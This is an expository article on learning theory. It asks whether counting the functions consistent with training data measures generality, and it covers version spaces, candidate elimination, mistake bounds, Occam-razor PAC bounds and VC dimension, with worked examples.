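# Counting the functions that fit the data as a measure of generality

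## What is being counted: functions, parameters and fit to the data

In machine learning, a computer produces a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. For example, it can use messages that people have marked as spam or not spam to produce a rule for sorting new messages. The rule is useful only if it generalises, meaning it gives correct outputs for inputs that were not among the examples. Fitting the examples does not guarantee this, because many rules usually fit the same examples but give different outputs for other inputs.

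To decide which rule to trust, researchers have counted the rules that fit the data, the cases that a single rule allows, and the share of a model's possible parameter settings that reproduce the examples. Some of them treat the result as a sign of how well the learner will do on new inputs. *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2026) makes a strong version of this argument. Rewriting a network's parameters does not change a count based on what the network does, so Bennett prefers such a count to any measure of the parameters themselves. Whether this preference is sound depends first on what one counts.

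### Functions and the data that constrain them

An input–output function assigns one output to every possible input. Two programs that give the same output on every input compute the same function, even if their code runs differently. The training data are a list of inputs, each paired with the correct output, and a function is consistent with the data if it gives the correct output for every input in the list. The hypothesis class is the set of functions the learner can express. The version space is the set of functions in the hypothesis class that are consistent with the data.

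*Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* (Mitchell, 1997), a textbook chapter, illustrates these terms with a man called Aldo, who enjoys his water sport only on some days. Each day is described by six attributes (sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water and forecast), whose values combine into 96 kinds of day. A function labels each kind of day yes or no, so there are 2^96 functions, about 8 × 10^28. A learner that considers only conjunctions, rules such as "sunny sky and strong wind", can express 973 of these functions.

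A smaller case can be worked out by hand. If an input consists of three binary digits, x1, x2 and x3, there are 8 input patterns, from 000 to 111. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 functions. If the training data are 111→1, 110→1 and 011→0, they fix three of the eight outputs and leave five free, so 2^5 = 32 of the 256 functions fit the data.

Of the 32 functions, 16 give 1 on an input outside the training data, such as 100, and 16 give 0. Mitchell explains this by pairing the functions. Each consistent function is paired with one that differs from it only on 100, and the second function is also consistent because 100 is not a training example. The same argument works for each of the five unseen inputs, so a majority vote among the 32 functions ties on each one.

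Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state the general result. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m training examples, exactly k^(n−m) functions fit the examples, and exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give each possible output at any unseen input. Their example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18 as both inputs and outputs. After the observations f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, 19^16 functions fit, about 288 quintillion, and they divide equally among the 19 possible values of f(0). Most people would guess that f(x) = x, and hence that f(0) = 0, but the cubic x^3 − 4x^2 − 6x + 9, with remainders taken after division by 19, also fits and gives f(0) = 9.

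Even short inputs allow a very large number of functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) uses inputs of seven binary digits, which give 128 input patterns and 2^128 functions. When half of the patterns are used for training, 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit the data. A learner that picks one of these uniformly at random does no better than chance on the other half.

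A smaller hypothesis class changes the count. If the only rules allowed for the three digits are conjunctions of unnegated variables, a rule can require some digits to be 1 but can't require any to be 0. There are 8 such rules, one for each subset of the digits, including the empty subset, whose rule always gives 1. The example 110→1 eliminates every rule that includes x3. The example 011→0 eliminates "x2" and the rule that always gives 1. This leaves "x1" and "x1 and x2".

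| Input | Training label | Consistent functions (of 32) with output 1 | "x1" | "x1 and x2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | none | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | none | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | none | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | none | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 32 | 1 | 1 |

The two conjunctions agree on 000, 001 and 010 and disagree on 100 and 101, so a learner with only these two functions left has a definite answer for three of the five unseen inputs. A learner with 32 functions left has a definite answer for none, so in this example the learner with more functions left knows less about new inputs.

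The definite answers can be wrong if the class omits the true function. The function "x1 or not x2" also fits all three examples, but it gives 1 on 000 and 001, where both conjunctions give 0. If it is the true function, the learner with the small class gets those two inputs wrong without warning. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point with two classes of equal size. One holds the 361 functions of the form ax + b, including f(x) = x. The other holds 361 cubics that share the leading terms x^3 − 4x^2, including the rival cubic. Using either small class limits overfitting, which means fitting the examples but getting other inputs wrong. Their sizes give no reason to choose the first class over the second.

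### Parameters and the functions they compute

Most learners store numbers, called parameters, rather than a list of functions. A fixed procedure turns the parameters and an input into an output. A perceptron, the simplest artificial neural network, multiplies each input digit by a weight, adds the products and a number called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. Deep networks stack many layers of such units, usually with a smoother rule for each unit's output. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to lower the loss, which measures the error on the training data. The usual method is gradient descent, which at each step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

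In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) introduced the term "parameter–function map" for the link between a model's parameters and the function it computes. If Θ is the set of allowed parameter settings and F is the set of functions the model can express, the map sends each setting θ in Θ to a function f_θ in F. Training searches for a setting in Θ, but generalisation depends only on the function that setting maps to.

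Many parameter settings can produce the same function. A perceptron with weights 1, 0, 0 and bias 0 computes "x1" on the three-digit inputs. So does a perceptron with weights 3, 1, 1 and bias −2, because its total is at least 1 when x1 is 1 and at most 0 when x1 is 0. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) describes running through all 2^24 settings, nearly 17 million, of a perceptron with seven binary inputs and weights of three bits each, and counting how often each function occurs. This can't be done for a large network because it has too many parameters and they vary continuously.

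Older measures of a model's complexity are based on its parameters. The simplest is the number of parameters, which is a poor guide to what a model can express or will learn. The network that Valle Pérez and colleagues used for seven-digit inputs has two hidden layers of 40 units, or about 2,000 parameters for 128 input patterns. It can express almost all of the 2^128 functions. According to Mingard and colleagues, the complexity of the set of hypotheses is what matters in statistical learning theory, and the parameter count is at best a proxy for it.

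A norm measures the overall size of the parameters. In the perceptron example, the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) is 1 for the first setting and about 3.9 for the second, although the function is the same. Norms can vary far more in real training runs. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on small pictures of clothing and tracked its path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output. The path norm began near 100,000 at the smallest training sets with one training algorithm and was near 0.1 with another, but the error on new pictures barely changed.

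Curvature is the last measure in this group. A trained network sits at a low point of the loss. That point is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. Networks at flat points often generalise better, but Bennett reports that rewriting the parameters can raise the measured curvature a hundredfold without changing any predictions.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

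The number of functions in a class that fit the data depends on both the class and the data. In the example, it is 32 for the unrestricted class and 2 for the conjunctions. It is not a property of any particular hypothesis, so it cannot be used to rank "x1" against "x1 and x2".

One way to rank hypotheses is by the number of cases each permits, which is the size of its extension. "x1" gives 1 on four inputs and "x1 and x2" gives 1 on two, so "x1" rules out less. Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, calls the size of the extension weakness, and argues that the weakest hypothesis that fits is the most likely to generalise if tasks are uniformly distributed. His definition counts the statements in a formal language that complete a given statement, whereas the example above counts inputs, but in both cases a weaker hypothesis is one that rules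 out less.

The count of permitted cases depends on the choice of output 1 to mean "permitted". If output 0 meant "permitted" instead, "x1 and x2" would permit six inputs and "x1" would permit four, which reverses the ranking. The word "general" is also ambiguous. Mitchell calls one hypothesis more general than another when it covers every case the other covers and some more, whether or not it is right about those cases. The rule that always gives 1 is the most general of the 8 conjunctions in this sense, but it is wrong on a training example. A hypothesis generalises well when it is right about new cases, which wide coverage does not guarantee.

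The share of parameter settings that fit the data, unlike a count of functions, depends on the parameters. It is the probability P(S) that a setting drawn at random from a stated distribution gives a function consistent with the training set S. P(S) is the sum of P(f), the probability of getting a particular function f, over all consistent functions. If the model is a table with eight entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, there is one setting per function and P(S) is 32/256, or 1/8. A model with three on/off switches, one for each digit that a conjunction may require, has 8 settings, of which 2 fit, so P(S) is 1/4. The second model has only 2 consistent functions, compared with 32 for the first, but the share of its settings that fit is twice as large.

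P(S) and P(f) also depend on how the settings map to functions. If each switch is replaced by a dial with four equally likely positions, and a digit enters the conjunction at only one of them, then 9 of the 64 settings give "x1" and 3 give "x1 and x2". A random setting that fits the data therefore computes "x1" three times out of four. If a digit instead enters at three of the four positions, the two counts swap, "x1 and x2" becomes more likely, and the prediction for 100 flips. P(S) is still 12/64, and the same two functions, with the same extensions, are consistent with the data.

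Other researchers favour a large share. Valle Pérez and colleagues use it in a bound on the expected error that gets tighter as P(S) grows. The related volume hypothesis, as Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) put it in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, is that regions of low training loss that generalise well take up much more of the parameter space than those that generalise badly, so gradient descent is simply more likely to land in them. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives a different version, in which relative volume is the main factor, apart from the loss, that determines which networks gradient descent produces. This second version is a claim about training, and it could be true even if the largest regions generalised badly.

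### What the claim requires

Advocates of these quantities claim that they measure generality better than parameter counts, norms or curvature do. It is hard to dispute one part of their argument, that a measure of generality should not change when the parameters are rewritten in a way that leaves the function the same. The function's predictions on new inputs also stay the same, so any change in the measure has no bearing on generalisation. But a quantity can be invariant in this way without measuring generality. The function's output on the input 000 is one example.

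So a count must also correlate with correct answers on new inputs, and no count can do that for every possible target. Any prediction for 100 is right for exactly half of the 32 functions that fit the three examples, however the learner chose it. Linking a count to correct answers therefore requires an assumption about which targets occur. The conjunction learner assumes that the target is a conjunction. Bennett's argument depends on its uniform distribution over tasks, and an argument from P(S) depends on real targets being among the functions that random parameters compute often. Each count also ranges over something that a person chose, whether a class, a language or a distribution over parameters. As the dials show, that choice can determine the answer, so it needs a justification that does not depend on already knowing the answer.

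The claim is also comparative, and the evidence that the comparison holds for networks people actually train is mixed. Zhang and Louis found that a bound built on P(S) ranked three image collections correctly by difficulty, while a well-regarded measure computed from the trained parameters gave nearly the same value for all three. However, their bound ignores how the network was trained, so it cannot reflect any benefit from the training procedure. Pakman and colleagues describe experiments on the volume hypothesis that seem to contradict each other. In one set, networks whose weights were redrawn at random until they fitted the training data generalised poorly. In another, volume estimates made with methods from molecular dynamics supported the hypothesis. The two sets used different amounts of training data, and in their own experiments on networks with binary weights, Pakman and colleagues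 found that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

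## Version spaces and the ordering of hypotheses from specific to general

Researchers kept track of every hypothesis that fits the data long before they trained large neural networks. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described a method for doing this in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy, the use of measured spectra to work out the structure of molecules. The method keeps all the rules that fit the examples so far, instead of committing to one, and removes those that don't fit new examples.

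The simplest way to find the version space is to list every hypothesis in the class and cross off those that get an example wrong. In *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, Mitchell notes that this always works if the class is finite, but that listing every hypothesis is unrealistic for all but the smallest classes. His alternative, candidate elimination, stores only the most specific and the most general members of the version space.

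### An ordering based on the inputs covered

A hypothesis covers an input if it outputs 1 for that input. In Mitchell's ordering, "x1" is more general than "x1 and x2" because "x1" covers both inputs that "x1 and x2" covers, plus two others.

The ordering leaves many pairs unranked. "x1" and "x2" both cover 110 and 111, but "x1" also covers 100 and 101, while "x2" also covers 010 and 011, so neither is more general than the other. A count of covered inputs agrees with Mitchell's ordering wherever that ordering applies, because the more general hypothesis always covers more inputs. But the count also compares hypotheses that cover quite different inputs. Anyone who prefers the larger count in those cases needs a reason beyond the ordering.

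A member of a version space belongs to the general boundary if no other member is more general than it, and to the specific boundary if no other member is more specific. Mitchell's representation theorem states that, when both boundaries exist, a hypothesis in the class fits the data exactly when it is at least as general as some member of the specific boundary and at least as specific as some member of the general boundary.

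To prove this, suppose h lies between s, from the specific boundary, and g, from the general boundary. Since s fits the data, it covers every training input with label 1, and so does h, because h covers everything that s covers. Since g fits the data, it covers no training input with label 0, and neither does h, because h covers nothing that g leaves out. So h fits the data. For the converse, take any consistent h in a finite class. If some consistent hypothesis is more general than h, move to it, and repeat. The moves never return to an earlier hypothesis, so they must eventually stop, at a member of the general boundary. Moving to more specific hypotheses instead reaches the specific boundary.

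### Candidate elimination step by step

When an input with label 1 arrives, the learner deletes any member of the general boundary that fails to cover it. It replaces each member of the specific boundary that fails to cover the input with the least general hypotheses above it that do. When the label is 0, the learner deletes any member of the specific boundary that covers the input, and replaces each member of the general boundary that covers it with the most general hypotheses below that member that don't. It keeps a replacement in the specific boundary only if some member of the general boundary is at least as general, and a replacement in the general boundary only if some member of the specific boundary is at least as specific.

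For the eight conjunctions of three binary digits, the general boundary starts as the rule that always gives 1, and the specific boundary starts as "x1 and x2 and x3". The first example, 111→1, changes nothing, because every conjunction covers 111. The second, 110→1, shows that "x1 and x2 and x3" is too narrow. Dropping x3 gives "x1 and x2", which covers 110. Dropping x1 or x2 instead would not help, because the rule would still require x3.

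The third example, 011→0, shows that the rule "always 1" is too broad. The learner can narrow it by requiring one digit to be 1. The rules "x2" and "x3" still cover 011, so only "x1" works.

| Example | Specific boundary | General boundary | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | "x1 and x2 and x3" | always 1 | 8 |
| 111→1 | "x1 and x2 and x3" | always 1 | 8 |
| 110→1 | "x1 and x2" | always 1 | 4 |
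| 011→0 | "x1 and x2" | "x1" | 2 |

No hypothesis lies between "x1", which covers four inputs, and "x1 and x2", which covers two, so the version space contains only the boundary hypotheses. The examples would give the same result in any order.

A boundary can have more than one member. In Mitchell's example of Aldo's water sport, three days that Aldo enjoyed and one that he didn't enjoy reduce the 973 rules to six. The specific boundary is "sunny, warm and strong wind", which covers 8 of the 96 kinds of day. The general boundary has two members, "sunny", which covers 32, and "warm", which covers 48. The other three rules each combine two of the three conditions.

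The learner can classify some new days without knowing which of the six rules is right. If every member of the specific boundary covers a day, all six rules do. If no member of the general boundary covers it, none of the rules does, so the learner classifies a rainy, cold day as a no. But only three of the six rules cover a sunny, warm day with light wind, and only two cover a sunny, cold day with strong wind.

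### Why the learner needs a restricted class

These definite answers come from the restriction to conjunctions. Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner with no restriction on its class cannot classify any unseen case. If the class contains all 256 functions of three digits, the specific boundary after the three examples is the function that gives 1 only on 110 and 111, and the general boundary is the function that gives 0 only on 011. Each matches the three examples, but they disagree on all five other inputs.

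A majority vote does not help either. Each consistent function has a partner that differs from it only on the unseen input, so the vote on that input is a tie.

The pairing works only if every function's partner is also in the class, which is not true for conjunctions. For example, changing "x1" only on 100 gives a function that covers 101, 110 and 111, and no conjunction covers exactly those three inputs. Without such partners, the remaining hypotheses can agree on an unseen input.

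Mitchell concludes that a learner without prior assumptions has "no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances". The no-free-lunch theorems apply similar averaging to whole learning algorithms. Mitchell calls a learner's assumptions its inductive bias, defined as a minimal set of statements that, added to the training data, would make the learner's classifications follow by deduction. If candidate elimination answers only when all the hypotheses in the version space agree, its bias is the single assumption that the target function is in the class. This is enough because the target is then one of the hypotheses that agree.

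### Majority votes and the number of mistakes

The functions in a version space often disagree about an input, but the learner must still give an answer. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, studied learners that receive inputs one at a time, predict 0 or 1 for each, and then see the correct output. The halving algorithm predicts the output that most of the consistent functions give, then removes the functions that were wrong. Littlestone credits earlier forms of the idea to Barzdin and Freivald, to Mitchell and to Angluin.

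If the target is in the class, the algorithm makes at most log2 |C| mistakes, where |C| is the number of functions in the class. Each mistake removes at least half of the version space, because at least half of the remaining functions gave the wrong output. The target is never removed, so the version space always contains at least one function and can halve at most log2 |C| times.

With the eight conjunctions, this limits the learner to 3 mistakes. The vote is unanimous on 111, but it ties four to four on 110, then two to two on 011, then one to one on 100. A learner that breaks every tie the wrong way makes all three mistakes and then has the right function. With the 973 rules for Aldo, the limit is 9 mistakes. With all 2^96 functions, it is 96, which is no guarantee because there are only 96 kinds of day.

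The bound requires no probabilities and holds for any inputs in any order, even if an opponent chooses them to cause mistakes. Mitchell also interprets the vote as a probability. If every hypothesis in the class is equally probable before the data arrive, the share of the version space that gives 1 on an input is the probability that 1 is correct. Giving each function equal probability is different from giving each parameter setting equal probability. In the earlier example with dials, a random setting that fits the data computes "x1" three times in four, so weighting the vote by settings breaks the tie on 100.

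The size of the version space can also overstate how hard prediction is. One of Littlestone's examples is the class of functions that give 1 on exactly one input. With three binary digits there are 8 such functions, so the bound is 3 mistakes, and with 20 digits there are about a million, so the bound is 20. The halving algorithm makes at most one mistake in either case, because it predicts 0 while more than one function remains, and its first mistake identifies the target.

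The larger group of functions can even be the wrong one to follow. Littlestone gives a table of nine functions on eight inputs, a1 to a8. Five of the functions each give 1 on only one input, a different one of a1 to a5. The other four all give 1 on a6, and on a7 and a8 they give the four possible combinations of outputs. Suppose a6 comes first. Five of the nine functions give 0, so the halving algorithm predicts 0. If that is wrong, the four remaining functions can cause two more mistakes, on a7 and a8, for a total of three.

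A learner that predicts 1 on a6 does better in the worst case, with a total of at most two mistakes. If it is wrong, the five remaining functions can cause only one more mistake, and if it is right, the other four can cause only two. Littlestone proves that the best general strategy compares how many further mistakes each group can cause, and that the number of functions in a group is only a substitute for that count.

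### Choosing questions by how they split the version space

Some learners can choose which input to ask about next, which Mitchell compares to the game of twenty questions. The best question is an input for which half of the hypotheses in the version space give 1 and half give 0, because either answer removes half of them. If the learner can always find such a question, the number of questions it needs to identify the target is log2 of the version space's size, rounded up. For the six rules about Aldo, this is three questions, and the sunny, warm day with light wind is a good first one.

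The logarithm of the size measures how much the learner still has to find out before it knows the target. *Information, prediction, and query by committee* gives a weighted form of this measure. Each function in the class has a prior probability, and the information gained from a label is the logarithm of the version space's total probability before the label divided by its total probability after. If the eight conjunctions are equally probable, 111→1 provides no information, and 110→1 and 011→0 provide one bit each. The total is two bits because a quarter of the class remains.

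If all 256 functions are equally probable, each of the three labels provides one bit, for a total of three. The unrestricted learner therefore gains more information from the same data than the conjunction learner, but that information concerns only the inputs it has already seen, so it cannot predict the label of any of the five unseen inputs. It can also ask perfect questions, since every unseen input splits its 32 remaining functions equally, but it needs five of them to identify the function, one for each unseen input.

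In other classes, no question splits the version space evenly. If the target gives 1 on exactly one of eight inputs, each question answered 0 removes only one hypothesis, and the learner may need seven questions instead of three. In the same class, a learner can predict outputs with at most one mistake. The count is 8 in both cases, but it is a poor guide to the number of questions or mistakes without further facts about how the hypotheses differ.

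### Wrong labels and very large boundaries

Candidate elimination assumes that every label is correct. Suppose the target is "x1", but 110 is mislabeled as 0. The only conjunctions that fit 111→1, 110→0 and 011→0 are "x1 and x3" and "x1 and x2 and x3". Both give 0 on 100, where the target gives 1, so every hypothesis in the version space is wrong on that input. If the learner later receives the correct label for 100, it has no hypotheses left.

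An empty version space can also mean that the class does not contain the target. In Mitchell's example, the target rule accepts sunny and cloudy days but rejects rainy ones. The narrowest conjunction that covers both a sunny and a cloudy day must allow any sky, so it also covers the rainy day. The learner cannot tell from the empty version space whether a label was wrong or the class was too small.

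Later versions of the method tolerate some errors. Mitchell's 1979 extension allows a fixed number of wrong labels. Hirsh (1994), in *Generalizing Version Spaces*, builds a separate version space from each piece of information and keeps the hypotheses that all of them share. This handles ambiguous and inconsistent data because an uncertain example can contribute a larger set of hypotheses than an exact reading of it would.

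The other difficulty is the size of the boundaries, which were supposed to save the learner from storing a long list. Haussler (1989), in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains*, restates his 1988 result that even for plain conjunctions, the general boundary can grow exponentially with the number of examples. For example, with six binary digits, let 111111 have the label 1, and let 001111, 110011 and 111100 have the label 0. A consistent conjunction must require a 1 in at least one of the first two digits, at least one of the middle two and at least one of the last two. The most general ones require exactly one from each pair, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them. With 40 digits and 20 such negative examples, the general boundary has 2^20 members, just over a million.

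The specific boundary in this example always has one member, the conjunction of all the digits. For plain conjunctions it never has more than one, so a learner can compute it from the examples with label 1 and then check it against the rest, as Haussler points out. This method fails when each example is a scene containing two objects and the rule says that objects with certain properties exist. Both boundaries can then grow exponentially, and deciding whether any hypothesis fits the examples is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

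### Whether the method favours the most general hypothesis

Candidate elimination does not select a single member of the version space. Mitchell describes another algorithm, Find-S, which selects the most specific member. He does not defend this choice, and writes that it is "unclear" whether to prefer the most specific hypothesis, the most general one or something in between.

He states that Find-S has to assume every input gets 0 unless the learner's other knowledge implies 1. In the three-digit example, Find-S would return "x1 and x2" and predict 0 on 100 and 101. A learner that chose "x1" instead would predict 1 on both, relying on the reverse assumption. The three training examples support neither assumption.

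A preference for the most general hypothesis is also ambiguous when the general boundary has several members. "Sunny" and "warm" both fit Aldo's four days, and neither is more general than the other in the ordering. "Warm" covers more kinds of day, 48 to 32, but only because Mitchell's description has three kinds of sky and two air temperatures. With four temperatures, one of them still "warm", there would be 192 kinds of day, of which "sunny" would cover 64 and "warm" 48. Counting would then favour "sunny", although Aldo's tastes and the four observed days were the same.

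*Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (Haussler, 1986) comes closest in this early work to an argument for generality. It compares a learner that returns the most specific consistent conjunction with one that returns the consistent conjunction with the fewest terms. When there are many attributes and the target uses only a few, the paper's upper bound on the number of examples needed is far smaller for the second learner. When the attributes are binary, the conjunction with the fewest terms is always in the general boundary, because dropping any term to make it more general would stop it from fitting the data.

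But the bound is small because there are relatively few short rules, not because of how many inputs the rule covers. Haussler applies the same analysis to disjunctions, rules such as "x1 or x2", where each additional term makes the rule more general. "x1" covers four inputs and "x1 or x2" covers six. The consistent disjunction with the fewest terms is therefore in the specific boundary, so the analysis favours a specific hypothesis here, whereas it favoured a general one among conjunctions.

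## Occam arguments that count hypotheses

Haussler's bound for conjunctions with few terms was small because few such conjunctions exist. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues generalized this idea in *Occam's Razor* (1987). They showed that a program learns reliably if it can quickly find a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits whatever examples it receives. Their standard of reliability was probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984 and in which the learner, with high probability, returns a function with a low error rate.

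The paper's title refers to the principle, usually credited to the medieval theologian William of Occam, that simpler explanations are preferable. Computer scientists have often cited the theorem to justify that principle, but critics argue that simplicity plays no part in the proof, which counts hypotheses.

### The bound for a finite class

Unlike Littlestone's mistake bounds, the theorem assumes that the examples come independently from one probability distribution over inputs, and that new inputs will come from the same distribution. The error of a function is the probability that it is wrong on a new input. The distribution can be anything, and the learner does not have to know it.

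Let H be a class of |H| functions that the learner fixes before seeing any data, and call a function bad if its error is above e. A bad function fits one random example with probability less than 1 − e, so it fits m independent examples with probability less than (1 − e)^m. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. H contains at most |H| bad functions, so the chance that at least one of them fits all m examples is at most |H|(1 − e)^m.

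The learner wants this chance to be no more than a small number d. Since 1 − e is at most exp(−e), it is enough that |H| exp(−em) ≤ d. Taking logarithms gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e.

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − d that every function left in the version space has error e or less. Kearns and Vazirani derive the bound in the same way in a textbook chapter also called *Occam's Razor* (1994).

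For example, let e be 0.05, let d be 0.01, and let the class have 2^20 functions, about a million. The formula gives 370 examples. A function that is wrong 5% of the time fits 370 random examples with a probability of about 6 in a billion, and a million such chances add up to about 0.006. Doubling the size of the class adds only 14 examples, because the formula uses the logarithm of the size.

| Class | Number of functions | Possible inputs | Examples needed (e = 0.05, d = 0.01) |
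|---|---|---|---|
| A single function | 1 | any number | 93 |
| Unnegated conjunctions of 3 digits | 8 | 8 | 134 |
| Mitchell's rules for Aldo | 973 | 96 | 230 |
| Any class of 2^20 functions | 1,048,576 | any number | 370 |
| Conjunctions of 20 digits, negation allowed | at most 3^20 | 1,048,576 | 532 |
| All functions of 20 digits | 2^1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | about 14.5 million |

For the class of all functions, the bound requires more examples than there are inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, a random sample of 14.5 million examples leaves about one input unseen on average, so the bound guarantees only that a learner makes few mistakes after seeing nearly every input.

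The bound does not conflict with the earlier result that half of the unrestricted consistent functions are wrong on any given unseen input, because it gives a useful guarantee only for small classes, and for most targets no function in a small class will fit the data for long. Suppose the target is "x1 or not x2" and the learner considers only the eight conjunctions. The rule "x1" fitted the three examples in the earlier table, but it is wrong on two of the eight inputs. If the inputs are equally likely, the chance that it fits 134 random examples is 0.75^134, or about 2 in 10^17. The learner almost certainly ends with an empty version space instead of a wrong rule. So the bound holds even if the target is outside the class, but it does not guarantee that any function in the class will fit.

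The learner has to fix the class of functions before seeing the examples. If someone writes down one function and then finds that it is right on 93 random examples, they have good reason to trust it. But someone who looks at the examples first can always write down a function that stores their labels and gives 0 everywhere else. Different labels would have led to a different function, so the class has to include every function they could have written down this way.

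Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, cautions that the 99% confidence applies to the procedure before the learner draws its sample. Strictly, that confidence implies nothing about the particular function the learner then selects.

### Why short rules form a small class

Suppose every rule has a binary description. There are 2^20 − 1 binary strings shorter than 20 digits, so at most that many rules have descriptions that short. If one of these rules fits 370 random examples, the bound applies to it. The choice of language determines which rules have short descriptions, but the calculation works for any language the learner fixes before seeing the examples.

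With 1,000 binary digits and negation allowed, there are 3^1000 possible conjunctions, and the bound requires about 22,000 examples. Only about 1.3 billion of these conjunctions use three digits or fewer, and restricting the hypotheses to them lowers the requirement to 513 examples.

Finding the shortest rule that fits is often too hard in practice. For conjunctions, the learner has to choose the fewest terms that together exclude every example with label 0, which is a version of set cover, an NP-complete problem. Kearns and Vazirani instead have the learner repeatedly add the term that excludes the most remaining examples with label 0. If the target has k terms, this produces a rule with roughly k log m terms, which is longer than necessary but still comes from a fairly small class.

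Blumer and colleagues therefore allowed rules longer than the shortest one. Their "Occam algorithm" may return a description whose length grows with the number of examples, m, but no faster than in proportion to m^α for some α below 1. Without this limit, a table of all the examples would qualify, and Kearns and Vazirani point out that nobody would expect such a table to predict anything. As α approaches 1, the number of examples the theorem requires goes to infinity.

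### Counting labellings when the class is infinite

A perceptron whose inputs and weights can be any real numbers can compute infinitely many functions, so ln|H| is infinite and the bound is useless. But on m particular inputs, these functions can produce at most 2^m different lists of outputs, or labellings. The growth function of a class is the largest number of labellings its functions can produce on any m inputs.

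In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many ways a linear classifier can label a set of points. Sterkenburg credits this work with introducing the link between a class's capacity and generalisation. For example, suppose a classifier uses a line through the origin to separate four points in the plane, no two of which lie on the same line through the origin. As the line makes half a turn, it crosses each point once, which gives four ways to divide the points. Either side can be labelled 1, so the classifier can produce 8 of the 16 possible labellings.

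Cover's general formula for m points and n adjustable weights is 2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n−1)], where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. It requires the points to be in general position, meaning that no n of them lie in a common boundary through the origin. For m = 4 and n = 2, it gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8. If the line does not have to pass through the origin, there is a third weight, and the formula gives 14 of the 16 possible labellings. When the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings give 1 to one pair of opposite corners and 0 to the other pair.

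A class shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every labelling of them. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer et al., 1989) gives the example of intervals on the number line. Intervals can pick out any subset of two points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. For linear classifiers with an offset in n dimensions, it is n + 1.

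A finite class H has VC dimension at most log2|H|, because shattering v inputs takes 2^v different functions. The eight conjunctions reach this limit of 3, since they shatter the inputs 011, 101 and 110. The class of functions that give 1 on exactly one input has VC dimension only 1, however many inputs there are, because none of its members gives 1 on two inputs.

The Sauer–Shelah lemma uses the VC dimension to bound the growth function. A class of VC dimension v produces at most C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, v) labellings of m inputs. For v = 3 and m = 100, the bound is 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751, out of 2^100 (about 10^30) possible labellings. Lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, and by Cover's formula they produce exactly 9,902 labellings of 100 points in general position.

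A proof that goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis uses these counts by introducing a hypothetical second sample of m examples. A bad function that fits the first sample will probably get at least em/2 of the second sample wrong. The proof then pools all 2m examples and divides them into halves at random. For any one labelling with at least em/2 mistakes, the chance that every mistake falls in the second half is at most 2^(−em/2). The class produces only a limited number of labellings on the 2m inputs, so the union bound can add up these chances over labellings instead of functions. If the VC dimension is finite, the number of labellings grows no faster than a power of m, while the chance for each one shrinks exponentially, so with enough examples the total falls below any d.

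The version in Blumer and colleagues' 1989 paper requires the larger of (4/e) log2(2/d) and (8v/e) log2(13/e) examples. With the same e and d as before, that is 3,851 examples for lines in the plane, which are an infinite class. For the functions that give 1 on exactly one input, it is 1,284 regardless of the number of digits. The simple count requires fewer examples with 20 digits (370) but more with 100 digits (1,479).

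These are worst-case figures, and learning a specific class often takes far fewer examples. Blumer and colleagues describe learning what counts as a "medium build" from men's heights and weights, where the true rule is a rectangle, such as 150 to 185 pounds and 5'4" to 6'0". The learner returns the smallest rectangle that contains all examples labeled 1. This rectangle can be wrong only in the four strips between it and the true one. If each strip of probability e/4 along the inside of the true rectangle contains an example, the total error is below e. That takes (4/e) ln(4/d) examples, or 480, while the general formula for VC dimension 4 gives 5,135.

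The VC dimension can also differ greatly from the number of parameters. Sterkenburg gives a standard example, the class of functions that output 1 where sin(αx) is positive. These functions have a single parameter, α, but for any m there are m inputs that they can label in all 2^m ways. This makes their VC dimension infinite, so no number of examples gives a guarantee that holds for every distribution.

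### Whether simplicity does any of the work

The argument from the theorem to Occam's razor has four steps. If a learner fixes a small class of rules in advance, any member that fits enough random examples is probably accurate. Rules with short descriptions form a small class. A short rule that fits enough examples is therefore probably accurate. So when a short rule and a long rule both fit, the short one is more likely to be accurate.

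The theorem applies to small classes of rules, and short rules form a small class because there are few short strings. This is a reason to trust a short rule that fits the data, but not to trust it more than a long one. The theorem gives no information about rules outside the class, so the long rule might be just as accurate, or more so.

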